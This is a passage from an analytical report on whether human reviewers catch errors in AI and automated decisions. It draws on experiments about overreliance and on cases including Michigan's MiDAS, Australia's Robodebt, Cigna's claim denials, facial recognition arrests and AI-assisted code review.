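Lane and colleagues reported in 2025 that both groups with AI outperformed the people working alone. In a newer version of the findings, which Wright (2026) describes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not, and the reasons led evaluators to reject more entries that an expert panel would have advanced. The explanations did not improve the quality of decisions in either version, but it is less clear whether they cancelled out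 the benefit of the advice. The benchmark is also less reliable than a heart diagnosis, since experts can be wrong about which young projects have promise.

The working-paper version links the result to the high mental load of rapid screening, which would make lack of time part of the cause. The experiment could not test this explanation because every group did the same rapid screening. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), an earlier version by the same team, found that evaluators who engaged more closely with the AI's advice overrode it more often. This fits the explanation, but evaluators who already doubted the advice may simply have spent longer on it.

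Explanations also take up attention that could go to the case. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they considered AI advice on a shift plan. When the advice came with an explanation, people looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. They said they liked the explanations, but they accepted about as much of the advice as they did without them and were no more confident in their decisions.

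Explanations have helped more on other tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. People who saw only the AI's answer recovered from 27.5% of its errors. Those who also saw an explanation by a language model recovered from 47.5%, which still left more than half of the errors uncorrected. They also agreed with more of the AI's correct answers (89.2%, compared with 62.5%). Explanations may have helped here and not with the competition entries because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument, while an entry can't show how the project will turn out.

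Average accuracy doesn't reliably show whether an explanation helps people catch errors. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise their accuracy, even if they catch fewer of its mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, but the researchers caution that this does not show that people got better at telling good advice from bad. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), written explanations made people rely on the AI somewhat more without making them more accurate. An agency that adds explanations to its software should therefore measure what share of the AI's errors reviewers catch, both before and after the change.

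### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a suggested mark that was easy to check. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, beside a list labelling each of the five answers right or wrong, and could work out the fair mark in seconds. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, making the suggestion too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient. The researchers told half of the teachers that the mark came from a colleague and the other half that it came from an AI.

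When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave final marks that were 1.38 points from the fair one on average, compared with 1.58 points when the suggestion was labelled as AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the label made no clear difference.

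The label seems to have mattered less than the suggestion itself. The suggested mark was wrong by three points, and teachers' final marks were still off by nearly 1.5 points on average even when they thought a colleague had suggested it. No group marked the same exercise without a suggestion, so some of this error may reflect teachers' own views about marking. Still, the result suggests that overreliance on AI is partly an ordinary reluctance to depart from any number people are given.

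Goulas and colleagues think that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is weaker than for the effect itself, because teachers rated the AI as less able than a human grader in both situations, and gave those ratings after choosing a mark. *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) also found that AI opinions in themselves influence people. When 977 students, graduates and professionals decided which research abstracts were relevant, the AI's appraisals consistently biased their choices.

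In both the grading study and the innovation study, the AI influenced reviewers more when its verdict was negative. The studies covered only teachers and competition judges, so this may not hold for other reviewers. If it does, reviewers are more likely to leave wrongful refusals in place than wrongful approvals, which would add to the risk in Medicare's WISeR pilot.

### When errors become rare

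The AI in all these experiments was wrong far more often than most organisations would tolerate. In the alien puzzles, 40% of its advice was flawed, and every mark the teachers saw was wrong. A deployed system may be wrong in 1% of cases or fewer, and people are bad at spotting things they rarely see.

The best evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a particular letter among similar shapes, or a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. When fewer of the images contain a target, people miss more of the targets that do appear and are quicker to say there is none. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published this finding, known as the low-prevalence effect, in 2005, and *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation* (Godwin, Menneer and colleagues, 2015) summarises it.

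Other studies have repeatedly found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. It also cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, although rarity is probably not the only cause. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports the effect in a task without separate images, and *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports it when people look for several targets at once.

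Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and its error rate falls from 20% to 2%, while the share of errors that reviewers miss doubles from 20% to 40%. The number of missed errors falls from 40 to eight. It would have fallen to four if reviewers had still missed only 20% of errors.

The effect also weakens the financial case for review. In the benefits example, once the AI's error rate fell to 0.2%, careful review broke even at $3,750 per error. If the rarity of errors also cut the detection rate from 80% to 60%, the break-even cost would rise to $5,000. So an agency that relies on a detection rate measured when its AI was poor may overestimate the value of review after the AI improves.

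The exact figures from visual search shouldn't be applied to case files, because a wrongly refused claim doesn't stand out from its surroundings as a gun does, and a caseworker has to reason about it as well as notice it. But the general pattern seems likely to hold, since a reviewer who has approved 200 sound decisions in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be sound too.

Slowing people down does not seem to help. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including forcing people to take longer and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts with many targets, during which people learned whether they had been right. It also made them raise more false alarms.

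Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for rare or common targets, and they attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. But when people search for a common and a rare target at the same time, they still miss the rare one more often. Mind wandering should affect both targets, so it can't easily explain the whole effect.

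Expectations about what the target looks like probably matter too. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mixed in test images with known targets and told people whether they had been right. People then missed fewer rare targets, but the improvement was mainly for the kind of target in the test images. Eye tracking showed that they had become better at looking in the right places but did not inspect more of each image. A reviewer who often sees an AI misread dates may become good at catching wrong dates but remain poor at catching misapplied rules.

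### Which failures more time would cure

In the alien puzzles, lack of time clearly caused some of the failures. The answer was on the screen, and people who worked without a timer found it more often. But they still followed 41% of the flawed advice, so removing the timer would have prevented only about three in ten of the failures that occurred under it.

More time probably wouldn't have helped the doctors much, because they could already replay each recording as often as they liked. They needed to know how accurate the AI currently was and whether their own recent answers had been right. The teachers, by contrast, more or less had the correct mark in front of them. For rare targets, the experiments suggest feedback and practice rather than longer searches.

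Time still matters. The people in these experiments had enough of it to examine the material, so the results show how people perform when that need is met. A clinician with thirty seconds for a long medical file can't weigh evidence she hasn't read, and feedback won't change that. Even patent examiners, who had hours for each application, did worse work when given less time.

An agency could test whether its reviewers miss errors because they lack time by giving two groups of them the same files, some with known errors, and allowing one group twice as long. If the group with more time catches many more errors, the agency needs more reviewers or fewer cases. If both groups miss the same errors, hiring more reviewers would waste money.

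### How a laboratory differs from an office

These experiments were short. The alien puzzles took 20 minutes, the doctors heard 40 recordings, and each teacher corrected a single suggested mark. Ten correct suggestions were enough to establish the mammogram AI's credibility. A caseworker may see thousands of correct recommendations over several months, and could come to trust a system much more than any of these participants did. Short sessions also can't show whether reviewers learn a system's weaknesses over time.

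Nobody's job depended on the result, either. The alien study paid a $3 bonus to the best performer in each group, and the grading study gave 50 euro cents to charity for each completed survey. Real reviewers can face complaints, lawsuits or dismissal. Those risks might make them check more carefully, or make them reluctant to overrule a machine in case they are wrong.

No manager counted completed cases either. The timer in the alien study came closest to that kind of pressure, but participants could ignore it without missing a deadline or letting cases pile up. A reviewer with a daily quota probably feels more pressure, so the rise from 41% to 59% may understate the effect in a busy office.

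Staff may also know things about a case that a volunteer can't, and child-welfare call screeners have rejected wrong scores from a risk-scoring tool on the job.

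## Investigations of AI decisions in policing, benefits and insurance

Staff at Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used to be reluctant to accuse claimants of fraud, because they thought it too punitive. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company that advised the agency, saw this reluctance as a fault and recommended that the agency change its culture. In 2013 the agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could find people guilty of fraud without any staff involvement.

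### How MiDAS found fraud

Five people the agency had accused later sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* explains how the system worked. MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with what claimants had said. If the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14. If no answer arrived in time, MiDAS recorded deliberate fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even when the claimant also indicated that she had not meant to give false information. The software could not determine intent, which is what separates fraud from a mistake.

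MiDAS usually made these findings at night. It then issued demands for repayment, plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If people didn't pay, the agency took their tax refunds and then part of their wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the five, faced a penalty of $28,380 on top of an alleged overpayment of $7,095. She had not answered a questionnaire that appeared in her online account ten months after her benefits ended. She said she never saw it, though she admitted deleting some of the agency's emails.

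CSG had proposed that the software suggest a decision and an examiner review it, with a manager approving any departure from the suggestion. But the agency wanted to automate as many parts of the claims process as possible, according to a summary of the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a later appeal ruling in the same dispute.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was short of money. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3%, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). Carr also reports that the state's auditor had found the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments, and lists efficiency, less fraud and more revenue as the aims of the new automated system.

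### What the agency found when it checked

The agency later reviewed the fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. The figures below come from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The last column is calculated from them.

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Findings reversed |
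|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

Carr and others give an error rate of 93%, but newspapers were already reporting that figure in January 2017, seven months before the agency announced the full results. The 85% figure is better for cases the software decided alone, but it measures wrong accusations of fraud. In most of the reversals, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not tried to cheat.

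In the table, the error rate is about half as high for cases that investigators handled. Investigators may have helped, but the agency didn't assign cases to them at random, so those cases could have been stronger to begin with. Staff also applied the same "logic trees", or fixed decision rules, as the software. An examiner who followed them had to find fraud if the claimant hadn't replied, even if she had doubts. The 44% reversal rate after human involvement suggests that reviewers add little protection when told to apply the same rules as the software.

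One common fault was averaging quarterly wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but entitlement depended on what a person earned in each week of unemployment. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported, about halfway through the review of cases with staff involvement, that the agency had averaged wages in 72% of the cases it reversed. An examiner could have found this mistake by asking the employer for weekly figures, but not by rereading the software's calculation.

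Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that nobody acted on his advice. According to the same court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the director switched off automatic fraud findings around August 2015 after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, the US Department of Labor warned her that software is not allowed to make such findings. She replied that the agency could find no such limit in the regulations.

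Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million, and in January 2024 a judge approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people. By then, some had lost their homes or gone bankrupt. The replacement system, MiUI, went live on 9 November 2026. *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) reports that the state wants it to automate routine work so that staff can give more attention to complicated claims. Reviewers could then have more time per case, unless the agency uses the savings to cut staff.

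### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used the same kind of averaging on a larger scale. Welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office held yearly totals. The scheme spread each total evenly across the year and compared the result with what the person had declared. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then lost her job. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to owe money for all 13 fortnights in which she correctly declared nothing.

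Until the scheme began, staff investigated mismatches like this one before raising a debt. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, found that the designers removed people from the process to raise as many debts in a week as the department usually raised in a year. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings* reports that the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week by Christmas 2016. If the staff who handled the old workload had tried to check every notice, they could have spent only about a fiftieth as long on each one.

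In Naito's terms, the government raised the volume far above reviewers' capacity and then set the review time to zero. No surge of claims forced this. The commissioner's preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes public servants going to great lengths "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". The evidence of motive is much better here than in most cases because the Commission could examine internal documents and question officials.

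The Commission called the removal of people a key factor in the harm. That is plausible, but putting people back would not have been enough. Averaging was an unreliable way to establish a debt, and a reviewer who checked only the software's arithmetic would have approved almost every notice. Reviewers would also have needed payslips, or the time to obtain them, and permission to drop a debt if there were no payslips.

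The Australian government's robodebt scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations*. Some went without food, and some died by suicide. In June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million. About 125,000 people will share A$475 million of it. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, about three times what it had wrongly collected. In September 2026 Parliament passed a law exempting the new payments from tax and income tests.

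The institution did eventually pay for its errors, but about a decade after the officials who approved the scheme had counted the savings. A manager who expects to have moved on by then has little financial reason to pay for review.

The Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) says that neither had happened by April. It also says that under newer automated assessments, a person who asks for a review can get only another assessment, after which the system decides again. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that later reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural reasons why governments build such systems. The government has said that it created thousands of permanent public service jobs,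 which would matter more for review if some of those staff check automated decisions.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, doctors signed these rejections, but ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, obtained internal records showing that they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of the more than 300,000 claims they denied over two months in 2022.

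Cigna's PxDx system relied on a list of tests and procedures that the insurer accepted for particular illnesses. Software flagged claims that didn't match the list, and doctors signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors did not see patients' records.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent three minutes on each, as Utah judges typically do on a warrant application, the work would have taken 15,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 40 doctors full time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that reviewing each rejection by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors and was "not efficient".

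In a 2014 presentation, Cigna estimated that adding a certain nerve test to the PxDx list would allow it to reject more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per rejected claim. The company was then paying every claim for the test without looking at the files. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and then a doctor looking at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars. On those figures, careful review would have cost more than it saved, so rejecting the claims made financial sense only if doctors did almost no review.

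Cigna also expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so patients would bear most of the cost of wrong denials. The company sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. ProPublica does not report a similar score for accuracy. If doctors were scored only on speed, Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis would predict that they put speed ahead of accuracy.

Few people would pursue a $350 claim as far as Nick van Terheyden, a doctor who appealed when Cigna refused to pay for his vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been justified.

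Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that ProPublica's description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them was incorrect. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so a denial affects who pays but doesn't prevent anyone from getting care. The last point is fair and limits the harm. But Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers, and a system can speed up approvals while producing denials that nobody reads. The Hospitalist reports that members in California have sued, alleging that the company broke a state rule requiring a thorough and fair review.

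The records are strong evidence that the review was nominal, because no doctor can assess a medical file in 1.2 seconds. They don't show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and most may have been correct.

### Arrests after a facial recognition match

Facial recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs and returns the faces that most resemble the suspect's. Police forces generally tell officers to treat a match as a lead and to find other evidence before making an arrest.

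Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after software matched poor surveillance footage of a shop theft with his old driving licence photograph. They handcuffed him in front of his young daughters and held him overnight. *AI Use in the Criminal Justice and Immigration Systems Requires Strong Safeguards* (Bryant, 2026) quotes a letter in which Williams lists what officers should have looked for, such as an eyewitness, phone location data or a fingerprint.

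Officers had carried out a further check, but it was a poor one. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams, they showed a set of photographs to a security contractor who had watched the footage but had not been in the shop. The software had picked Williams because he resembled the man in the footage, and she was likely to pick him for the same reason, so her choice added little independent evidence. A judge could have stopped the arrest by refusing the warrant, but judges normally see only what the police submit.

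The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) found the same problem outside Detroit. Its reporters examined 23 police departments with detailed records and found that 15 of them, in 12 states, had arrested people identified by AI without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most of the eight known wrongful arrests the newspaper reviewed, officers could have ruled the person out with basic police work, such as checking an alibi or comparing tattoos.

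The public accounts don't show that the detectives were short of time, or that less busy ones corroborated more of their matches. Workload is a plausible explanation, since checking an alibi can take a detective hours and the software produces a match in moments, but the detectives may simply have believed the software. An officer eventually told Williams that "the computer must have gotten it wrong".

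Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition match, or on a witness picking the person from a photo line-up held directly after a match. The city also agreed to audit past cases in which it had used the technology to obtain a warrant. The line-up rule is probably the more useful part, because without it officers could have kept treating the witness's choice as corroboration when the witness was only responding to the same resemblance the software had found.

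### Police reports that software drafts

Police reports influence whether prosecutors bring charges and what defence lawyers advise. Draft One, which the body-camera company Axon launched in 2024, uses a language model to draft a report from the audio on an officer's camera. The officer is supposed to correct the draft and then sign it.

In one respect, the officer is unusually well placed to review the software's draft, because she was there. She can add what she saw, smelled or thought, which the software can't get from the recording. However, she may write the report hours later, and a fluent draft could fill gaps in her memory. The teachers in the Greek experiment stayed close to a wrong mark even though the evidence against it was on the same page, while an officer has to rely partly on memory.

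Axon sells the product largely as a way to save time, which gives departments a reason to want short reviews. But it may not save time. *No Man's Hand* (Adams et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial in a police department in which AI assistance did not make report writing faster. Officers may have spent the time checking the drafts carefully, but they might also have spent it filling in missing details or fixing awkward text.

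To find out, a department would need to compare each draft with the signed report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported in *Axon's Draft One is Designed to Defy Transparency* (2025) that the product did not keep the original draft. An Axon product manager said the company chose this to avoid creating more disclosure work for police and prosecutors. Without the draft, nobody can calculate an override rate, let alone a detection rate. If a false statement turns up in court, it is also hard to tell whether the officer wrote it or failed to remove it from the draft.

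Under Utah's 2025 law, a police report written with AI must disclose that fact, and the officer must certify that she checked it for accuracy. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires a disclosure and the officer's signature, but it makes departments keep the first draft for as long as the final report and record who used the AI and which footage it drew on. Utah's certification shows only that an officer signed, while California's records let a department count how often officers changed the draft. The department could also check a sample of reports against the recordings to find errors the officers missed.

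Many departments may never do this without outside help. Wroblewski (2026) writes in *AI in Criminal Justice* that most criminal justice practitioners lack the time and expertise to evaluate the tools companies sell them.

### The call screeners who doubted the score

The best evidence that reviewers can do better comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. In 2016 the county began showing screeners a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the child's risk of being removed from home within two years. Investigation was the default for the highest scores, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to decide against it.

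A technical fault then caused the software to calculate some of the scores from wrong data. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen. They found that screeners had changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, which showed that they were using it. However, the screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, including when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

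Nobody had warned the screeners about the fault, so it worked rather like a hidden test. It also happened during real work, with real consequences, which makes up for some of the weaknesses of short experiments. Screeners were less likely to follow wrong scores, but this does not mean they caught every one. A score counted as wrong if the model would have produced a different one from correct data, so the study can't show whether each child was really in danger.

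What did these workers have that others lacked? The table compares them with the reviewers in the other cases.

| Reviewer | Evidence apart from the system's output | Freedom to disagree | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny call screener | The caller's account and the family's records | Yes, with a supervisor's approval for the highest scores | Followed wrong scores less often than correct ones |
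| Michigan examiner | The claimant's file | Little, if she applied the fixed rules | The agency later reversed 44% of the findings |
| Cigna medical director | A patient file that the process did not require her to open | Unclear | Signed denials in 1.2 seconds on average |
| Detective with a face match | Whatever she went out and found | Yes | Some made arrests without corroboration |

The detectives were also free to disagree, so that freedom was not enough. The screeners probably benefited from the order of their work. Their job required them to take in the allegation and look up the family's history, so by the time they considered the score, they already had something to compare it with. A detective with a match has to find something to compare it with, and a Cigna doctor would have had to open a file that her employer's process let her ignore.

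Experience may also have helped, because call screening existed before the score and at least some of the staff had made these decisions without it. An agency that automates a task and then hires reviewers can't assume they have that experience, and even experienced staff may lose the skill if they seldom practise it.

The study did not measure how much time screeners had per call, so it can't show that a manageable workload explains their success. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed and observed workers who used the tool. They found that the workers drew on case details the model did not capture, but also felt organisational pressure about how they used the score.

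The pressure alleged in a lawsuit against another health insurer, Humana, seems more severe. According to a federal court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the plaintiffs claim that the company disciplines and dismisses staff who depart from its algorithm's predictions about patients' care. They also claim that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. Even if that figure is accurate, it wouldn't apply to all denials, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. If the claim about discipline and dismissal is true, extra time would do little to help Humana's reviewers, because they would know which files to object to but be afraid to do it.

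Michigan's staff similarly recognised that the system was finding too much fraud, but it ran for almost two years before the director switched it off. The Robodebt Commission seems to have been addressing the same weakness when it recommended proper channels for frontline staff to report concerns. A reviewer who sees the same wrong result twenty times in a week has found a fault in the system, and she needs a way to stop it recurring as well as permission to correct the results she has seen.

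### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people who supervise automated systems can end up taking the blame for them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish suggests that human operators can similarly protect a technological system by taking moral and legal responsibility for a failure they had little control over. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both concentrated on the operators' mistakes and gave less weight to the design of the systems they were struggling to understand.

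By her argument, institutions have a reason to keep a nominal review step even if it catches nothing, because a named person will have approved any decision that turns out badly. Van Terheyden's denial letter carried the name of a doctor who had handled tens of thousands of claims that month. The press named her, although Cigna's managers had designed the process and tracked its speed, and the company's lawyers had approved it.

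Elish's argument fits some cases better than others, and it does not excuse everyone who signs off on a decision. A clinician who must clear a file every thirty seconds has little control, and blaming her for a missed detail is unfair. Cigna's doctors had somewhat more control. They knew they were signing medical decisions without reading the records, and they had professional duties of their own. The Detroit detectives had a good deal of control and departed from policy anyway.

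Police can also blame software for their own decisions. The officer who said that the computer had got it wrong was blaming it for an arrest that police had chosen to make. Because Draft One's drafts are not kept, a department can blame an officer for the software's error, or an officer can blame the software for her own. Keeping the drafts would help to settle such disputes.

It would be fairer to judge a reviewer's responsibility by whether she had the evidence, time and authority to reach a different decision. If she did not, the responsibility belongs mainly to whoever set the quota or wrote the rules. Making managers answer for those choices would also give them a reason to fund real review.

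### Why these cases can mislead

Journalists and inquiries look for serious failures, not for agencies whose reviewers routinely correct the software, so a collection of investigations will make human review look worse than it is. The Allegheny result came to light only because the county's system had a fault and researchers could reconstruct the correct scores. There may be many offices like it, and also many nominal reviews that went unnoticed because the people affected paid the bill without challenging it.

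Except for MiDAS, the cases also don't show how often errors occur. The Washington Post examined eight wrongful arrests that followed facial recognition searches, but nobody knows how many searches police run or how many innocent people plead guilty afterwards. The MiDAS figures are more useful because the agency reworked nearly all of the findings that people hadn't appealed.

Cost pressure is even harder to prove, and timing can mislead. In 2012, a year before MiDAS started, Michigan announced that it would lay off up to 400 of its roughly 1,200 unemployment insurance workers. WNMU-FM's *Michigan unemployment workers to be laid off* (2012) reports that the state blamed a fall in federal funding, which it said happened because caseloads had halved since 2009, and that 179 of the workers were temporary staff. The state had also signed the main software contract in August 2011, so the layoffs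 can't have prompted it. Managers may have found it easier to cut staff because they expected the software to do the work, but the dates alone don't establish that.

Documents about money are better evidence of cost pressure than dates are. Cigna's presentation gave a figure for the savings, and a former executive said that real review would have required many more doctors. The Robodebt Commission had officials' own records of their aims. There is nothing comparable for the facial recognition arrests, and those detectives might have skipped the same checks even with half as many cases.

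## Human review in AI laboratories and software teams

Software companies keep unusually good records of review. To change the company's code, a programmer submits a pull request, a set of edits that a colleague normally reads before it joins the main program. The system logs who read it, how long they took, whether they commented, and whether anyone later undid the change. Programmers also took up AI early and heavily, so these logs show how human review changes when the volume of work multiplies.

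### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company would measure progress by the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that were accepted) per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

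The average active developer went from 21 to 44 pull requests a month. More developers were active too, so total pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The table converts He and colleagues' percentages into counts for every 100 pull requests before the target.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests submitted | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
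| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

The company's staff reviewed a smaller share of the work and probably read it less closely. They commented on more code than before, but nine times as many pull requests got no human review. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have read a fixed amount carefully and approved the extra work without close reading.

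A person who approves code without commenting may still have read it carefully, since sound code may need no comment. The share of pull requests checked by AI reviewers also rose from about 19% to 84%, and these reviewers may have raised the obvious problems before people did. However, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which should have given people more to comment on.

Waiting times rose and then partly recovered. Among pull requests that received human comments, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours before the surge, 114 hours at its peak and 73 hours in 2026. Company-wide delays fell back further, mainly because more work bypassed human review, so the queue would have appeared to be clearing to managers who watched the overall figure.

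Reviewers scrutinised code less because they had so much more to read, not because they treated AI-written code more lightly. Compared with the same author's other work in the same month, pull requests labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review.

The company's target probably contributed to the problem, because it rewarded merged pull requests, which are easy to count, and set no goal for how closely anyone read them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis would predict this result. Money wasn't scarce either, since monthly spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. He and his colleagues suggest also setting targets for the coverage and depth of review, and deciding in advance which code can be merged without human review.

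### What reversions can reveal

Although code received less review, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After adjusting for how busy developers were, He and colleagues also found that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project in the two weeks after merging AI-written code.

These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. They also give some support to the view that much human code review was unnecessary. If human reviewers had been catching many serious faults, letting almost a third of pull requests through without human review should have caused visible problems, unless the AI reviewers were catching the same faults.

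But a reversion happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a change, and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Counting reversions works for code that breaks the product on the day it goes live, but it misses security holes that nobody has exploited yet and working code that nobody on the team understands. He et al. accept this limitation.

AI may also have changed what programmers do when they find a fault. At the levels of AI use in April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that each developer submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall and 1.4 times as many reversions. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones. If AI has made repairs so easy that programmers seldom undo a change, the reversion rate could fall even while the number of faults grows.

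In a better test, experienced engineers would rework a random sample of merged changes, half from before the surge and half from after it, without knowing which were which.

### Where the extra code goes

If reviewers can't keep up and nobody bypasses them, work should pile up before it reaches customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for this backlog among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier.

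Developers who had adopted every generation of AI tools, up to agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits (saved sets of edits) and submitted about two and a half times as many pull requests, but they worked on only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the release figure leaves out any effect of unattended agents, because they can't publish software themselves.

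Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which each stage combines what the previous stage produced with fresh human work. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. For a single stage in which both inputs matter equally and both start at 1, that gives

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code alone raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%, because the people downstream limit output. Doubling both the code and the human work doubles output. These figures give code and human work equal weights to keep the arithmetic simple, but any weights produce a ceiling.

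Review is only one of the human stages in that chain. People also have to decide what is worth building, test it with users and prepare the release. The study doesn't show how much of the gap each stage causes, and its measures of quality are indirect. Human bottlenecks of some kind seem to have held products back on GitHub, whereas the company that He and colleagues studied kept merging 85% of its pull requests, and its shortage of reviewers mostly reduced the checking.

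Slower releases aren't necessarily a loss, because some of the code that never shipped may not have been worth releasing. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use did not rise, and a growing share of new apps reached almost nobody.

### Handing routine code to automated reviewers

Meta had a similar shortage of review time. According to *RADAR at Meta* (2026), the number of code changes per developer rose 51% while reviewers' time stayed flat, and the share of changes that got a timely review fell. The company built RADAR, which scores the risk of each change, automatically reviews and merges the safer ones, and sends the rest to people.

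RADAR has merged more than 331,000 changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that engineers reverted these changes a third as often as others, and that they caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the system picks the easy cases. If easy changes are that much less likely to cause problems no matter who reviews them, the figures would be the same even if RADAR's review step did nothing.

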